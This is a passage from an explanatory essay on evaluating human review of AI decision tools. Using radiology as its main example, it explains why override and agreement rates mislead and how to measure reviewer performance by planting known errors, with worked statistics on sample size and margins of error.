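Many organisations count overrides instead, since the number is easy to collect. But it doesn't show whether the overrides were right. Suppose an AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans, and three radiologists each override it 100 times by switching to the opposite answer:

| Radiologist | AI errors caught (of 100) | Right outputs rejected (of 900) | Correct readings |
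| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled | 80 | 20 | 960 |
| Mediocre | 50 | 50 | 900 |
| Overrides at random | 10 | 90 | 820 |

All three have an override rate of 10%, but the first adds 60 correct readings to the AI's 900, the second adds none and the third removes 80. In general, where *H* and *F* are again the shares of wrong and right outputs that the reviewer rejects:

Override rate = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*

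With *p* and the override rate both at 10%, *H* could be anything from 0 to 100%.

The same problem affects agreement rates. An audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. A perfect reviewer would also agree with such a system 95% of the time if it were right that often, but if it is right only 80% of the time, the police are accepting at least 15 wrong assessments in every 100.

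Some guidance treats a reviewer's frequent agreement with a system as a sign that the decision is actually automated. Green objects that more overrides won't help if people override badly, and a reviewer with a quota to meet could reject outputs at random. A log of overrides is still useful if it includes the reasons, as the UK regulator, the ICO, recommends in *Human review*, because the reasons may reveal a recurring fault.

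### Planting errors that the tester knows about

Airport security can directly measure how well screeners detect threats. Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and gives screeners immediate feedback on whether they caught them. The EDPS suggests using this technique to keep reviewers of automated decisions alert. The UK regulator suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful.

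A hospital could add old head scans, whose diagnoses are already known, to a radiologist's ordinary work. The AI's output would be wrong on only some of them. Software would have to intercept the radiologist's reports on these scans before anyone acted on them.

The planted errors need to resemble the AI's real ones. In the emissions experiment, people caught most of the apparent typing mistakes but missed most errors that took an understanding of the rules to spot. A test full of obvious mistakes would therefore overstate how well reviewers catch the AI's errors. A collection of errors that radiologists had reported in the past would do the same, because it would leave out the ones nobody noticed. It would be better to run the AI on old scans whose diagnoses later tests have confirmed, and use a random sample of all its errors, including the bleeds it misses.

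A small test says very little about the detection rate. If a reviewer catches a share *H* of *n* planted errors, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

Margin = 1.96 × √[*H*(1 − *H*)/*n*]

For a reviewer who catches 80%, that gives:

| Planted errors | Margin of error |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | ±18 percentage points |
| 50 | ±11 |
| 100 | ±8 |
| 250 | ±5 |

About 100 AI errors are enough to estimate roughly what share of errors a reviewer catches. Estimating the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects takes a much larger sample, because right outputs are much more common. If the AI is right on 900 of 1,000 scans, a rise of one percentage point in false rejections means the reviewer rejects 9 more correct readings, while the same rise in detection means the reviewer catches only 1 more error.

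Suppose 100 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the radiologist catches 80% of the wrong outputs and rejects 5% of the right ones. That adds 80 correct readings per 1,000 and removes 45, for a net gain of 35. A test with 100 wrong outputs and 100 right ones would estimate this gain with a margin of about ±39, so it couldn't show whether the radiologist helps. With 100 wrong outputs and 1,000 right ones, the margin falls to about ±14, which is small enough to show that the radiologist helps.

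A hospital is unlikely to give one radiologist 1,100 test scans, but it could give 20 radiologists 55 each, with the AI's output wrong on 5 and right on 50. The result would describe the whole department, and its margin of error would be somewhat wider if the radiologists differed a lot from one another. The hospital should also spread the test scans over several months. If the AI is normally wrong on one scan in a hundred, a sudden run of errors would make the radiologists more alert than usual.

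### Comparing the reviewer with the alternatives

A hospital needs to know how well radiologists and the AI perform together and separately. The AI's own score on the test scans is easy to calculate. To get the radiologists' unaided score, the hospital would randomly choose some of the scans for them to read without seeing the AI's answer.

In the example above, the radiologist and the AI together get 935 of 1,000 scans right, compared with 900 for the AI alone. If the radiologist alone gets 800 right, the combination is the best of the three. If the combination got only 850 right, comparing it with the unaided radiologist would make it look like a success, even though the AI alone got 50 more right. The hospital should also count missed bleeds and false alarms separately, since a missed bleed usually does more harm.

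Testing reviewers once isn't enough, because they may become less attentive, lose skill or learn where the AI fails. Planted errors could have shown why the radiologists in the blood-clot study rejected fewer of the AI's flags by the second year.

A hospital needs about 80 planted errors in each round to have an 80% chance of noticing that the detection rate has fallen from 80% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 290 to notice a smaller fall, from 80% to 70%. A monthly test with 20 errors would reveal only a very large fall, although the hospital could combine several months' results.

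Test results should go to someone who can change how the oversight works. The ICO advises organisations to report them to senior management and to have a fallback if reviewers find a problem that casts doubt on the system. If reviewers do not improve decisions, managers might give them more time, show them better information, have them review only the cases where they help, or stop using the tool. Punishing the radiologists with the lowest scores would shift blame to them in the way Green describes, especially if nobody gave them the time or information to do better.

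These tests can show whether reviewers make a tool more accurate, but not whether anyone should use it. Green points out that even perfect reviewers couldn't prevent the harm from a system that violates people's rights when it works as intended, and that their success would make such a system harder to oppose.
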